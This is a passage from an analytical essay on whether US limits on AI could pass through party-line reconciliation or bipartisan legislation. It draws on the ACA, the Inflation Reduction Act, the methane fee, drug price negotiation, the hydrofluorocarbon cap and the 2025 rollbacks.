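|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Democrats | 2010 | 60 Senate votes, then a reconciliation bill with changes the House wanted |
| Dodd–Frank Act (financial regulation) | Democrats | 2010 | 59 Democratic seats and a few Republican votes |
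| Cancellation of Obama-era regulations (14 laws) | Republicans | 2017–18 | Congressional Review Act |
| Tax Cuts and Jobs Act | Republicans | 2017 | Reconciliation |
| American Rescue Plan (pandemic relief) | Democrats | 2021 | Reconciliation |
| Inflation Reduction Act | Democrats | 2022 | Reconciliation |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act (taxes and spending) | Republicans | 2025 | Reconciliation |

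Six of the seven laws relied at least partly on expedited procedures, special rules that avoid the filibuster. One of these, the Congressional Review Act, lets Congress cancel a recent agency regulation by simple majority but not create a new one. Dodd–Frank was the only one of the seven to pass entirely by the ordinary route, and Democrats had 59 Senate seats at the time.

All seven laws passed under unified control. Four two-year Congresses since 2009 have had unified control, and the first three produced two party-line victories each. The fourth, which ends in January 2027, has produced two so far, counting the immigration enforcement law of June 2026. The count depends slightly on definitions. Curry and Lee treat the 14 cancelled regulations as one victory, and their table omits the 2009 economic stimulus, which passed with only three Republican votes in the Senate.

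A party that wins unified control can therefore expect to pass about two big bills on party-line votes before the next election. Advocates of AI limits would need to get them into one of those bills, competing with health care, taxes and the party's other promises. Climate policy was included in one in 2022, after a decade near the top of the Democrats' list of priorities.

Supporters of the partisan route can fairly reply that these few laws were unusually important. Curry and Lee count each priority once, so the Affordable Care Act counts as much as a minor reform. Slow Boring also notes that a president's most famous achievements tend to be partisan laws. But bipartisan laws can be huge too. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, cost $2.2 trillion, about six times the climate and energy part of the Inflation Reduction Act. Republicans had proposed about $1 trillion, and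 the two parties reached agreement by funding each other's priorities until the bill had doubled.

### The immigration enforcement law of June 2026

The newest party-line law shows that partisan conflict can lead to a law while also making it harder to pass. In January 2026, two US citizens died in shootings during federal immigration operations in Minneapolis. As Superville and Binkley report, Democrats then demanded changes to immigration enforcement before they would fund the Department of Homeland Security, which led to a record-long shutdown. An ordinary funding bill would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, according to PwC's *Congress passes budget reconciliation bill for immigration enforcement funding* (2026). Republicans instead moved the money into a reconciliation bill, which they could pass without Democratic votes.

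Republican leaders still had trouble with their own members. The bill stalled over two additions: $1 billion for White House security, including for President Trump's new ballroom, and a fund of almost $1.8 billion for Trump's allies who said they were victims of political prosecution. The leaders dropped both. Even so, Axios' *Senate advances ICE funding through Trump's second term* describes an 18-hour vote-a-rama in which they had to keep defeating amendments on both subjects. One aimed at the fund failed by only 49 votes to 50.

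The Senate passed the bill 52 to 47 on June 5, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was the only Republican to vote against it. The House passed it 214 to 212 on June 9. Kevin Kiley, a California independent who sits with the Republicans, joined every Democrat in voting no, according to The Fiscal Times' *Republicans Pass Their $70 Billion Bill Funding ICE and CBP* (2026). Trump signed it the next day as the Secure America Act. It gave $38.5 billion to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, $26 billion to Customs and Border Protection and $5 billion to the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies.

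This was a short spending bill on an issue that Republicans treat as central to their identity, and it took almost half a year of conflict to pass. PwC correctly concluded that another reconciliation bill that year would be difficult. By November, Trump wanted $350 billion in extra defense money, but Santaliz (2026) reports in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that many House Republicans didn't want to spend their last weeks in power adding to the national debt. House leaders also had to cancel a procedural vote after 14 of their members failed to appear, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*.

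### What Democrats wanted in 2021 and 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act is the success people remember from a longer list of Democratic priorities, most of which also faced Republican opposition. The table covers the best-known priorities.

| Priority | Result | Who supported it, or why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic relief | Law, March 2021 | Democrats only |
| Climate, drug prices and corporate taxes | Law, August 2022 | Democrats only |
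| Infrastructure | Law, November 2021 | Both parties |
| Gun control | Narrower law, June 2022 | Both parties, after a broader bill fell short of 60 Senate votes |
| Semiconductors and science | Law, August 2022 | Both parties |
| Same-sex marriage | Law, December 2022 | Both parties |
| Rules for counting presidential electoral votes | Law, December 2022 | Both parties |
| Voting rights | Failed | Filibuster, which two Democratic senators refused to weaken |
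| Police reform | Failed | Talks with Senate Republicans collapsed |
| Ban on discrimination against LGBT people | Failed | Short of 60 Senate votes |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants | Failed | Short of 60 votes, and the parliamentarian advised against its use in reconciliation |
| $15 minimum wage | Failed | Same two obstacles, and eight senators in the Democratic caucus voted no |
| Preschool, child care and paid leave | Failed | Manchin refused |
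| Easier union organizing | Failed | Short of 60 votes, and a few Democratic senators withheld support |
| Abortion rights | Failed | Filibuster, and Manchin voted no |

Seven of the 15 priorities became law, five of them with support from both parties. Of the ten that never won significant Republican support, two passed. That 20% rate is consistent with the lower limit of 12% from Curry and Lee's figures, although the list is small and a different choice of priorities would change the result.

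Supporters of the bipartisan route can reasonably cite this record. On the last day of that Congress, Daniel Stid praised its "raft of landmark legislation, almost all of it on a bipartisan basis". Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* describes the usual alternative, in which most Democratic senators back a popular bill but Republicans or a few Democratic holdouts block it.

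But that description combines two causes of failure, the filibuster and disagreement among Democrats. At least four of the eight failed priorities (the minimum wage, the social programs, union organizing and abortion rights) didn't have the support of all 50 Democrats, so they would probably have failed even without a filibuster. Partisan conflict contributed, because a party that can't get any votes from the other side has to satisfy every one of its own members. A slightly larger Democratic majority would have made that less of a problem, but a less partisan tone might not have.

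The five bipartisan laws also make that route look easier than it was. Same-sex marriage and electoral vote counting became priorities partly because leaders saw that Republican votes were available. Other bills with support in both parties failed, including two that would have regulated technology companies. A privacy bill passed its House committee 53 to 2 in 2022. An antitrust bill to stop large online platforms from favoring their own products, led by a Democrat and a Republican, passed its Senate committee 16 to 6. Leaders never brought either bill to a vote of the full chamber. Of the bills discussed here, these two are the closest precedents for a law limiting AI companies.

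The table can't show whether the failed bills would have passed if they had been less partisan. Republicans objected to what the voting rights bill would do, and a different label would hardly have changed that. The case against partisanship is more convincing for issues like electoral vote counting, where members of both parties saw a problem and needed a way to fix it without appearing to give in.

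That law is a useful example because its subject was highly partisan. Democrats wanted to prevent a repeat of Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Curry and Lee describe how a group of 16 senators, led by Manchin and the Republican Susan Collins, spent more than a year on the bill and kept it narrow by leaving out voting rights and campaign finance. The narrow bill passed with little controversy, while a broader House version won only about ten Republican votes.

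### Whether the bipartisan route is still open for AI

AI policy began with more agreement than most issues. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation. AI was so new that neither party was identified with it, and sponsors could place a bill in a policy area where the parties weren't already fighting.

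This agreement weakened as lobbying became better organized and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Some of the early agreement may have existed only because the laws required so little. The evidence is limited because only about 2% of invited legislators took the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed.

Congress seems to have followed a similar path. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, told NOTUS that all 24 members of a bipartisan group had cosponsored an earlier set of AI proposals, but the same article describes the parties' current views as strikingly partisan. *What Washington Says About AGI*, however, used language models to find and score every member's public statements on artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most things people can. It found that few members take the idea seriously and that those who do aren't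 concentrated in either party. The two findings are compatible, since members may have divided over data centers and tech companies without yet thinking much about the most advanced systems.

At least one serious attempt at a bipartisan law was still under way in September 2026. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were preparing an AI safety bill, and considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That scope is narrow, much like the one that worked for electoral vote counting, but it would leave out much of what advocates of a pause or a licensing system want.

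Some advocates think seeking Republican allies has already done too much harm. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* called the failure to join the left one of the movement's biggest missed opportunities. The commenter argued that safety-minded people with no political home went to work for AI companies and helped them race, when they could have opposed them from outside. The essay's author replied that several prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, are worried about AI, and that much of the left doubts AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous.

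Partisan attention may also bring fewer active supporters than its advocates hope. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that showed people competing political narratives about AI and automation. The narratives changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action. The narratives were about AI's economic effects, so people might react differently to warnings about catastrophe.

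Timing may matter more than any of this. Democrats can't have unified control before January 2029, and any federal limit on AI before then needs Republican support. So people who expect the most dangerous developments in the next two years have a strong reason to keep the issue from becoming a Democratic one. Those who expect more time could use these years to make their cause a priority for the next unified government, as Democrats did with climate in the decade after the carbon cap failed.

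## Whether the wins were in spending or in binding rules

A party that makes AI limits a priority and wins unified control may still be unable to pass them. On the third view, the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act show only that a party can pass spending and tax measures on its own, and a cap on training runs or a pause is not a spending or tax measure.

The claim that party-line laws never impose binding rules is wrong, because the Affordable Care Act imposed many. The narrower claim that a party can't impose such rules with only 51 Senate votes is much harder to refute. The health law helps separate the two claims because Democrats passed it in two pieces, one with 60 votes and one without.

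### How the Affordable Care Act passed

The House passed a health bill in November 2009 by 220 votes to 215, with one Republican in favor. The Senate passed a different bill on December 24 by 60 to 39. All 58 Democrats and the two independents who caucused with them voted for it, and no Republican did. Democrats then began merging the two bills, but the merged text would have needed 60 votes in the Senate again.

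Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote before they finished the health care bill. Ted Kennedy of Massachusetts had died in August 2009, and a Democratic appointee was holding his seat until a special election. Scott Brown, a Republican, won that election on January 19, 2010, after promising to be the 41st vote against the bill.

Democrats still had the bill the Senate had already passed, and if the House passed exactly the same text, the Senate would not have to vote on it again. But many House Democrats thought the bill's subsidies were too small. They also opposed its tax on expensive employer health plans and a special deal on Medicaid costs for Nebraska, whose Democratic senator had been one of the last to agree. The leaders decided to pass the bill and then immediately amend it through a second one, using reconciliation instructions that Congress had put in its budget resolution the previous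 April.

On March 21, 2010, the House passed the Senate's bill by 219 to 212, with 34 Democrats and every Republican against. It then passed the amending bill by 220 to 211. President Obama signed the main law two days later. The Senate passed the amending bill on March 25 by 56 to 43, which would not have been enough votes under the ordinary rules. Republicans used the Byrd rule to remove two minor provisions on student grants, so the House had to vote again and passed the final text by 220 to 207.

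The two bills did quite different work:

| Subject | Main bill, 60 Senate votes | Reconciliation bill, 56 Senate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Must accept every applicant and may not charge sick people more | Extended a few rules to existing plans |
| Individuals | Must have insurance or pay a penalty | Changed the size of the penalty |
| Large employers | Owe a penalty if they offer no coverage and a worker gets a subsidy | Raised the basic penalty from $750 to $2,000 per worker |
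| Subsidies | Created them | Made them larger |
| Taxes | Taxed expensive employer plans from 2013 | Delayed that tax to 2018 and added one on investment income |

The main bill created almost all of the new duties. Once the law required people to have insurance, a simple majority could change the penalty for not having it, because the penalty was federal revenue.

Democrats could not include some provisions in the second bill. Obama had proposed a federal authority that could block large premium increases, but the drafters left it out because it would probably have broken the Byrd rule. A group of anti-abortion Democrats wanted tighter restrictions on insurance coverage of abortion, but those would probably have broken the rule too, so the group settled for an executive order.

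The one exception was a provision of the reconciliation bill that applied several of the main bill's insurance rules to plans that people already had. These rules included the ban on lifetime limits and the right of children to stay on a parent's plan until 26. It isn't clear why the provision survived. Better coverage raises the cost of employer plans, which the government doesn't tax as wages, so the provision would have had some effect on revenue. Republicans may also have seen little to gain from attacking popular protections. The provision widened the reach of rules that Congress had just enacted with 60 votes, rather than creating a new system of regulation.

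So the Affordable Care Act is good evidence that one party can regulate a large industry against united opposition, but only if it has 60 senators. It was also slightly easier to pass than a limit on AI would be. Insurers had offered in 2008 to accept every applicant if Congress required everyone to buy insurance. They later fought the bill, but they stood to gain millions of subsidized customers from it.

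### The clean electricity program

In 2021, when Democrats had 50 senators, they tried to get the effect of a regulation through spending, with a program for electric utilities that Manchin forced out of the Build Back Better Act. *The Clean Electricity Performance Program (CEPP)* (Lawson, 2021) explains how the program would have worked and why its designers didn't choose something simpler.

The simpler policy was a clean energy standard, which requires utilities to buy a rising share of their power from clean sources. But utilities and their customers pay for a standard, so it hardly changes the federal budget, and that makes it very vulnerable to the Byrd rule. The program copied the standard's targets but replaced the requirement with payments to utilities that met them and fees on those that missed them.

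From 2023 to 2030, each utility would have had to raise the clean share of the electricity it sold by four percentage points a year, compared with a national average of one point a year over the previous decade. A utility that met its target would have received $150 for every megawatt-hour of growth beyond the first 1.5 points. A utility that missed it would have owed $40 for every megawatt-hour of the shortfall and could not have recovered the money from its customers.

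Take an invented utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, half of them clean. Suppose that in some year after the program's first, when grants had a higher threshold, it raises its clean share to 54%. It has added 400,000 clean megawatt-hours, of which the first 150,000 earn nothing, so its grant is

250,000 × $150 = $37.5 million.

If it reaches only 53%, it gets no grant and owes

100,000 × $40 = $4 million.

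The last percentage point is therefore worth $41.5 million to the utility, and most of that is the lost grant. The utility's next target would start from the 53% it achieved, so it would not have to make up the missed point. It could also defer a grant or payment for up to two years, for example if a new wind farm opened late.

This would have put real pressure on utilities, but it wasn't a binding limit. Lawson points out that a utility would add clean power only as long as doing so cost less than missing the target, and some might choose to pay for missing it. Press reports at the time put the program's net cost at $150 billion over ten years.

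Both sides expected a fight over the Byrd rule. Third Way, a center-left policy group that supported the program, argued in *Don't Call it a Standard* that it met reconciliation's budget requirements. The American Action Forum, a center-right group, argued in *Reconciliation and the Clean Electricity Performance Program* that it should fail in the Senate. The parliamentarian had made no known ruling when Lawson wrote in October 2021.

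Manchin ended the program before it was formally tested. By mid-October the White House had heard that he completely opposed it, according to Axios' *Key clean power provision likely won't survive in Dems' spending bill* (2021). He said he objected to the spending because utilities were already moving to clean power, and paying them billions to continue "makes no sense to me at all" (Michigan Public, 2021). The objection had some merit, since Lawson notes that utilities which already planned to meet the targets might have received a windfall. But few existing plans were fast enough to reach the program's targets by 2030, so the government would also have been paying for substantial changes that utilities had not planned.

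The failure doesn't fit neatly with the idea that spending is easier to pass than rules. Democrats had turned a rule into spending to suit the Senate's procedures, and their 50th senator objected to the spending.

### The methane fee

The Inflation Reduction Act did impose a charge on one group of polluters. It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to charge oil and gas companies $900 for each metric ton of excess methane released in 2024, $1,200 in 2025 and $1,500 from 2026. Methane is the main component of natural gas and leaks from wells, pipelines and processing plants. It is a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, so the $1,500 rate is equivalent to about $54 per ton of carbon dioxide. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2025) calls the methane charge the first direct federal charge on greenhouse gas emissions.

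Many facilities would have paid nothing, because the fee applied only to those that reported at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and only to their methane above a threshold. For a production site, the threshold was 0.2% of the gas it sent to sale, and for some other facilities it was lower. A company could also offset emissions above the threshold at one site against another of its sites that was below it. The EPA estimated that 364 of the 2,112 facilities that reported under the relevant rules in 2022 would owe the fee, on emissions equal to about 0.3% of the national total.

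The law added exemptions from its methane charge. One covered emissions caused by unreasonable delays in permitting the pipelines needed to carry captured gas away, according to Jones Day's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Charges* (2022). Another covered wells that a company had permanently plugged the year before, according to the IEA's *Inflation Reduction Act 2022*.

The most interesting exemption was for facilities that complied with the EPA's methane standards. It would apply once those standards were in effect in all states, provided they would cut emissions at least as much as a version the agency had proposed in 2021. This gave companies a reason to want the standards in place, because complying with them would exempt a facility from the fee. Democrats had used a budget bill to support a binding rule. However, the EPA's power to write that rule came from the Clean Air Act, which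 Congress had passed decades earlier with votes from both parties, and frontier AI has no equivalent law.

The methane fee is evidence that a party can do more than hand out money. Democrats imposed a cost on a powerful industry with 51 votes, although they softened it with $1.55 billion to help cut emissions. The fee is weaker evidence that a party can impose binding limits, because a company could leak as much as before and pay. The EPA expected most of the reductions to come from repairs that cost less than the fee, and a company would have no reason to make repairs that cost more.

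The design also explains why the fee could survive the Byrd rule when a fine on sawmills without safety brakes probably could not. The section did not make leaking illegal, so the revenue was not a by-product of a separate duty. Congress's budget scorers also expected substantial revenue, with $850 million in 2026 and about $6.4 billion in total by 2031. Companies never paid the fee on that schedule, because Congress blocked the EPA's collection rule in March 2025, six months before the first bills were due.

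### Drug prices and a tax that nobody was meant to pay

The best counterexample to the third view is Medicare drug price negotiation, which is in the health part of the Inflation Reduction Act. When Congress created Medicare's prescription drug benefit in 2003, it barred the government from negotiating prices. The 2022 law made an exception for some of the drugs on which Medicare spends the most, provided they have no generic competitor and have been on the market for several years. The government chose 10 drugs for the first round, with prices that took effect in 2026, and the number rises to 20 a year from 2029.

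In each round, the government publishes a list of drugs, and each manufacturer signs an agreement to negotiate and hands over information such as its costs. The government then makes a written offer, which cannot exceed a ceiling set by a formula in the law. The manufacturer has 30 days to accept or make a counteroffer, and the two sides have to agree on a "maximum fair price" by a deadline.

A manufacturer that refuses to negotiate or to agree on a price faces an excise tax on its sales of the drug. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Provisions of the Budget Reconciliation Measure P.L. 117-169* (2023), the rate starts at 65% and rises in steps to 95%. These percentages understate the tax, because they apply to the price and the tax added together. If *p* is the price before tax and *r* is the rate, the tax *t* has to satisfy

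t = r × (p + t), which gives t = p × r ÷ (1 − r).

| Days of refusal | Rate | Tax on a drug that sells for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 65% | $186 |
| 91–180 | 75% | $300 |
| 181–270 | 85% | $567 |
| 271 onward | 95% | $1,900 |

The tax applies to every US sale of the drug, including sales to patients outside Medicare, and the company can't deduct it from its taxable income. No business could pay this for long. Opponents of the tax complain in the National Taxpayers Union's *Economic, Legal, Tax, and Health Policy Experts Agree* that Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated it would raise no revenue. They call it a device for enforcing price controls, which seems right as a description of its purpose.

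The parliamentarian, MacDonough, rejected a Republican challenge to the tax under the Byrd rule, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Most Drug Price Controls Ruled OK by Parliamentarian* (2022). The tax seems vulnerable to such a challenge because it raises no revenue.

The most likely reason is that the tax was part of a program with a large effect on the budget. Medicare pays for the drugs, so lower prices reduce federal spending. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, expected negotiation to cut the deficit by $25 billion in 2031 alone. Without a penalty for refusing, manufacturers would have had little reason to accept lower prices, and most of the savings would have been lost. The tax was therefore arguably a necessary term of a provision that saved money.

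MacDonough's advice on another part of the bill supports this reading. Democrats wanted to penalize companies that raised drug prices faster than inflation. As Fram (2022) reported in *Senate parliamentarian OKs most of Dems' drug price controls*, MacDonough accepted most of the drug price package but rejected the penalties for price increases on drugs sold to private insurers. The penalties for drugs bought by Medicare stayed in. The companies' conduct was the same in both cases, but the government was paying for the drugs only in Medicare.

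CBO originally expected negotiation, the inflation penalties and a redesign of Medicare's drug benefit to reduce deficits by $129 billion between 2022 and 2031. In 2026 it reported that the first two had saved less than expected and that the three together would now increase deficits. Most of the change seems to come from the redesign, which limits what patients pay. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates in *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* that the redesign might cost $200 billion to $300 billion, compared with $30 billion in the original estimate. This doesn't affect the law's validity, because the Senate applies the Byrd rule before a bill passes, using the estimates available at the time.

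Whether drug price negotiation counts as a binding limit depends on whether manufacturers can realistically opt out. A manufacturer can avoid the tax if it withdraws all its drugs, not just the selected one, from two federal programs that govern discounts in Medicare and Medicaid. Drug companies have argued in court that this is not a real choice. In September 2025 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed with two of them, holding that companies which dislike the government's prices "are free to stop doing business with the government" (reprinted in *Janssen v. RFK Petition Appendix*, 2025). The court also noted that Medicare and Medicaid account for almost half of the country's spending on prescription drugs.

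The Fifth Circuit also upheld the drug pricing program in August 2026 (Shaw, *5th Circuit upholds IRA drug pricing program, excise tax*). The judges accepted that the tax owed could be "staggering" but ruled that economic hardship isn't legal compulsion.

The program is therefore legally voluntary, and a strict version of the third view still holds, but in practice the manufacturers of all 10 drugs in the first round agreed to a price. The 2022 law shows that a party with 51 Senate votes can use a tax designed never to be paid to make an industry do something it strongly opposes. But Democrats could do this because the government was already the industry's biggest customer and wanted to pay less. Advocates of a similar tax on AI would have to find a federal program for it to protect.

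### A binding climate limit that both parties passed

Congress had capped one group of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons, 20 months before the Inflation Reduction Act. These chemicals are used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, and many trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of December 2020 requires the United States to cut their production and consumption by 85% from a baseline set mainly by use in 2011 to 2013. The required cut began at 10%, rose to 40% in 2024, and will rise to 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 and 85% in 2036.

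The EPA enforces this with allowances. No company may make or import the chemicals in bulk without one, and the agency issues fewer as the cap falls. Companies can trade allowances, but one can produce more only if another produces less. Nobody can pay the government to exceed the total. Violators face the same civil and criminal penalties as under the Clean Air Act. Advocates of a cap on AI training have this kind of law in mind. It would have had almost no chance under the Byrd rule because it involves no spending or taxes.

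The refrigerant cap passed through the ordinary legislative process, inside a bill of more than 5,000 pages that funded the government and provided about $900 billion in pandemic relief. The Senate approved the whole bill by 92 to 6, and the House approved the part that contained the cap by 359 to 53. President Trump threatened not to sign, in a dispute that did not involve the cap, because he considered the relief payments to individuals too small. He signed the bill on December 27.

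Low attention helped, as the Secret Congress theory predicts, but support from the companies the bill would bind mattered more. American chemical manufacturers had invested heavily in their own patented replacements for hydrofluorocarbons. Most of the world had agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, so the export market for them was going to shrink anyway. In 2017 a federal court ruled that the EPA couldn't use its existing powers to make companies switch, which put those investments at risk. Several states then began writing their own rules. A national phase-down would give the manufacturers a guaranteed market for the replacements and a predictable schedule.

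The lead sponsors were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell makes one of the replacements, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, where its competitor Chemours has its headquarters. Environmental groups and the US Chamber of Commerce both supported the bill, but it still took more than a year to pass. A dispute over adding it to a broader energy bill helped stall the energy bill in March 2020. The final compromise guaranteed allowances for uses such as asthma inhalers and restricted state regulation of some of those uses for several years.

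The EPA later estimated that the phase-down would avoid the equivalent of 4.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2050, and that the methane fee would avoid 34 million tons by 2035. The comparison is biased against the fee because the periods differ and the agency expected its methane standards to take over after a few years. Even so, the little-noticed bipartisan cap was a far bigger climate measure than the only emissions charge Democrats passed alone.

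The chemical makers could accept a cap because they had replacement products to sell, but developers of frontier AI have no replacement that would become more valuable if Congress capped training runs. Like the chemical makers, they dislike differing state rules, and they might accept some federal duties, such as safety testing or incident reports, in return for a single national standard. A limit on how capable their models can become would hurt them much more than those duties, and a national standard would do little to make up for it.

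## What was left of both laws after power changed hands

Republicans won unified control of the federal government in the 2016 and 2024 elections, and each time they tried to undo a law that Democrats had passed without Republican votes. They failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017. In 2025 they removed much of the climate part of the Inflation Reduction Act, less than three years after President Biden signed it.

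### What Republicans cut in 2025

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending law of July 2025, passed the Senate by 51 to 50 with the vice president breaking the tie, exactly as the Inflation Reduction Act had. It was also a reconciliation bill, so Republicans could cut the Democrats' tax credits without any Democratic votes. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes most of the changes to the climate provisions:

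| Provision | Under the 2022 law | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for new wind and solar power | Into the 2030s | Only for projects that began construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects | Into the 2030s | Kept, with new restrictions on foreign ties |
| Credit for existing nuclear plants | Through 2032 | Kept, with similar restrictions |
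| Electric vehicle credits | Through 2032 | Ended for vehicles bought after September 30, 2025 |
| Credits for home solar panels and efficiency | Into the 2030s | Ended after 2025 |
| Clean hydrogen credit | Construction must begin before 2033 | Construction must begin before 2028 |
| Clean fuel credit | Through 2027 | Extended through 2029, but smaller for aviation fuel |
| Credit for making clean energy parts | Full rate through 2029 | Earlier end for wind parts, with projected spending down by about half |
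| Methane fee | On emissions from 2024 | On emissions from 2034 |

Projects that met the deadlines keep their credits. Wind and solar farms that started construction before 2025 still qualify for an older pair of credits, which the 2025 law hardly changed. Many owners will therefore keep claiming credits for years.

The vehicle credits ended soonest, and ending them saves the government about $190 billion through 2034. The Joint Committee on Taxation's estimates for all the cuts, collected by the Congressional Research Service, add up to about $500 billion. When the law passed in 2022, the usual estimate for its whole climate and energy package was $369 billion. The estimates cover slightly different periods, but they differ mainly because expected demand for the uncapped credits had grown. Higher demand for an uncapped subsidy increases what the next majority can save by ending it, and by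 2025 these credits were a large source of savings for a party that wanted to pay for tax cuts.

The rest of the Inflation Reduction Act did better. The 2025 law kept the corporate minimum tax, the tax on stock buybacks and Medicare drug price negotiation, though it exempted more drugs for rare diseases from negotiation. In separate budget deals, Congress has taken back more than half of the act's extra money for tax enforcement.

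The methane fee still exists in law but has no effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA still has a legal duty to collect it, but can't issue a rule that is substantially the same as the one Congress blocked. The fee depends on emissions reports from oil and gas companies, and in September 2025 the agency proposed to let those companies stop reporting until 2034.

### Emissions projections before and after

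Rhodium Group, a research firm, regularly publishes projections of US greenhouse gas emissions. The projections are ranges that reflect different assumptions about fuel prices, technology costs and economic growth.

| Published | Policies assumed | Year projected | Cut from 2005 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Without the Inflation Reduction Act | 2030 | 24–35% |
| August 2022 | With the Inflation Reduction Act | 2030 | 32–42% |
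| 2024 | Policies before Trump's return | 2035 | 38–56% |
| September 2025 | Policies after the 2025 law | 2035 | 26–35% |
| July 2026 | Policies as of June 2026 | 2030 | 26–29% |
| July 2026 | Policies as of June 2026 | 2040 | 27–41% |

In its central scenario, Rhodium Group's *A Turning Point for US Climate Progress* projected that the 2022 law would deepen the cut in US emissions by 2030 from 30% to 40%. Rhodium's *Taking Stock 2025* (2025) then projected a much smaller cut for 2035 than the firm had projected a year earlier. The latest range of cuts for 2030, in *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), is entirely below the range projected in 2022 with the law and inside the range projected without it. US emissions are therefore now roughly on the path that Rhodium projected in 2022 for a country without the Inflation Reduction Act.

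The 2025 law did only part of the damage. Data centers have also pushed up electricity demand, and the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. Kolus and colleagues assumed that it would also repeal the standards for power plants and for methane from oil and gas. Emissions would probably be higher still without the clean power that the Inflation Reduction Act's credits paid for.

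In 2022, the REPEAT Project, a modeling group led from Princeton University, estimated that the Inflation Reduction Act could cut annual emissions by about a billion tons in 2030 if the country more than doubled the pace at which it built power lines. Its July 2025 report, *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition*, estimated that the new law would raise annual emissions by about 190 million tons in 2030 and 470 million in 2035. The two estimates have different baselines. To separate what Congress did from what the president could do alone, the later one assumes that the Trump administration would repeal climate regulations and freeze unspent funds even without the new law. The larger effect in 2035 makes sense because projects that met the deadlines will still be running then, while many that would have followed them won't exist.

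### Investment since the cuts

Clean energy investment reached a record $277 billion in 2025, according to Semafor, partly because people rushed to buy electric vehicles before the credits ended. The Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports $59 billion of investment in the third quarter of 2026, 22% less than a year earlier. Spending on electric vehicles fell 42% and investment in wind power fell 40%. Investment in large solar and storage projects rose 3%, as developers hurried to claim the remaining credits and power demand grew.

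The figures for factories seem to conflict. The Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026) counts 418 solar, wind, battery and electric vehicle factories operating in the third quarter of 2026, up from 305 in early 2025. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How OBBBA Reshaped U.S. Clean Tech Manufacturing, in Charts* describes a steep fall in manufacturing projects and investment in many of these industries. Companies have cancelled $29 billion of planned clean manufacturing since 2018, and 79% of those cancellations came in 2025.

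Both accounts are right, because companies finished factories they had already started while planning fewer new ones. Manufacturing investment in the third quarter of 2026 was the lowest since early 2023, and nobody was building a new factory for wind parts.

US factories can now make 65 gigawatts of solar panels a year, but Rhodium expects the country to install only 8 to 52 gigawatts a year between 2030 and 2035. Some of these factories may need export markets or a policy change to stay open.

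### The Affordable Care Act after 2017

Republicans had campaigned against the Affordable Care Act for seven years by the time they had a chance to repeal it. The House passed a repeal bill in May 2017 by 217 to 213. The last version the Senate voted on was the "skinny repeal", a reconciliation bill that would mainly have ended the penalties for people who lacked coverage and large employers that didn't offer it. It failed by 49 to 51 in the early hours of July 28, when Republicans Susan Collins, John McCain and Lisa Murkowski joined every Democrat in voting no.

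That December, Republicans used their tax law to cut the penalty for individuals without insurance to zero from 2019, though the statute still requires them to have it. Congress postponed the act's tax on expensive employer health plans several times, then repealed it in 2019 with votes from both parties, before anyone had paid it. The methane fee, now postponed by ten years, could easily be repealed too.

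The 2025 law made larger changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act had offered states federal money to cover most adults with incomes below or just above the poverty line, and 40 states had accepted. The 2025 law kept this expansion and the federal government's 90% share of its cost. But from January 2027, most states must require many adults in the expansion to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, and must check their eligibility twice a year.

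Republicans also ended an increase in the Affordable Care Act's insurance subsidies without a repeal vote. Democrats had passed the increase in 2021, and the Inflation Reduction Act extended it only through 2025, so Republicans just had to let it expire. Democrats tried to force an extension in autumn 2025 by withholding votes to fund the government, but a 43-day shutdown ended without one.

*ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million*, by the health policy research nonprofit KFF, estimates that people who kept the same plan faced an average payment increase of 114%. The average monthly payment rose by less, from $113 to $178, according to Healthcare Dive, partly because many people chose cheaper plans with higher deductibles.

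The drop in enrollment depends on the measure:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who signed up, or whose plan renewed automatically | 24.3 million | 23.1 million | −5% |
| Marketplace enrollment in February, after payment | 22.1 million | 19.2 million | −13% |
| Everyone with individual insurance, in June | 25.2 million | 20.5 million | −18% |

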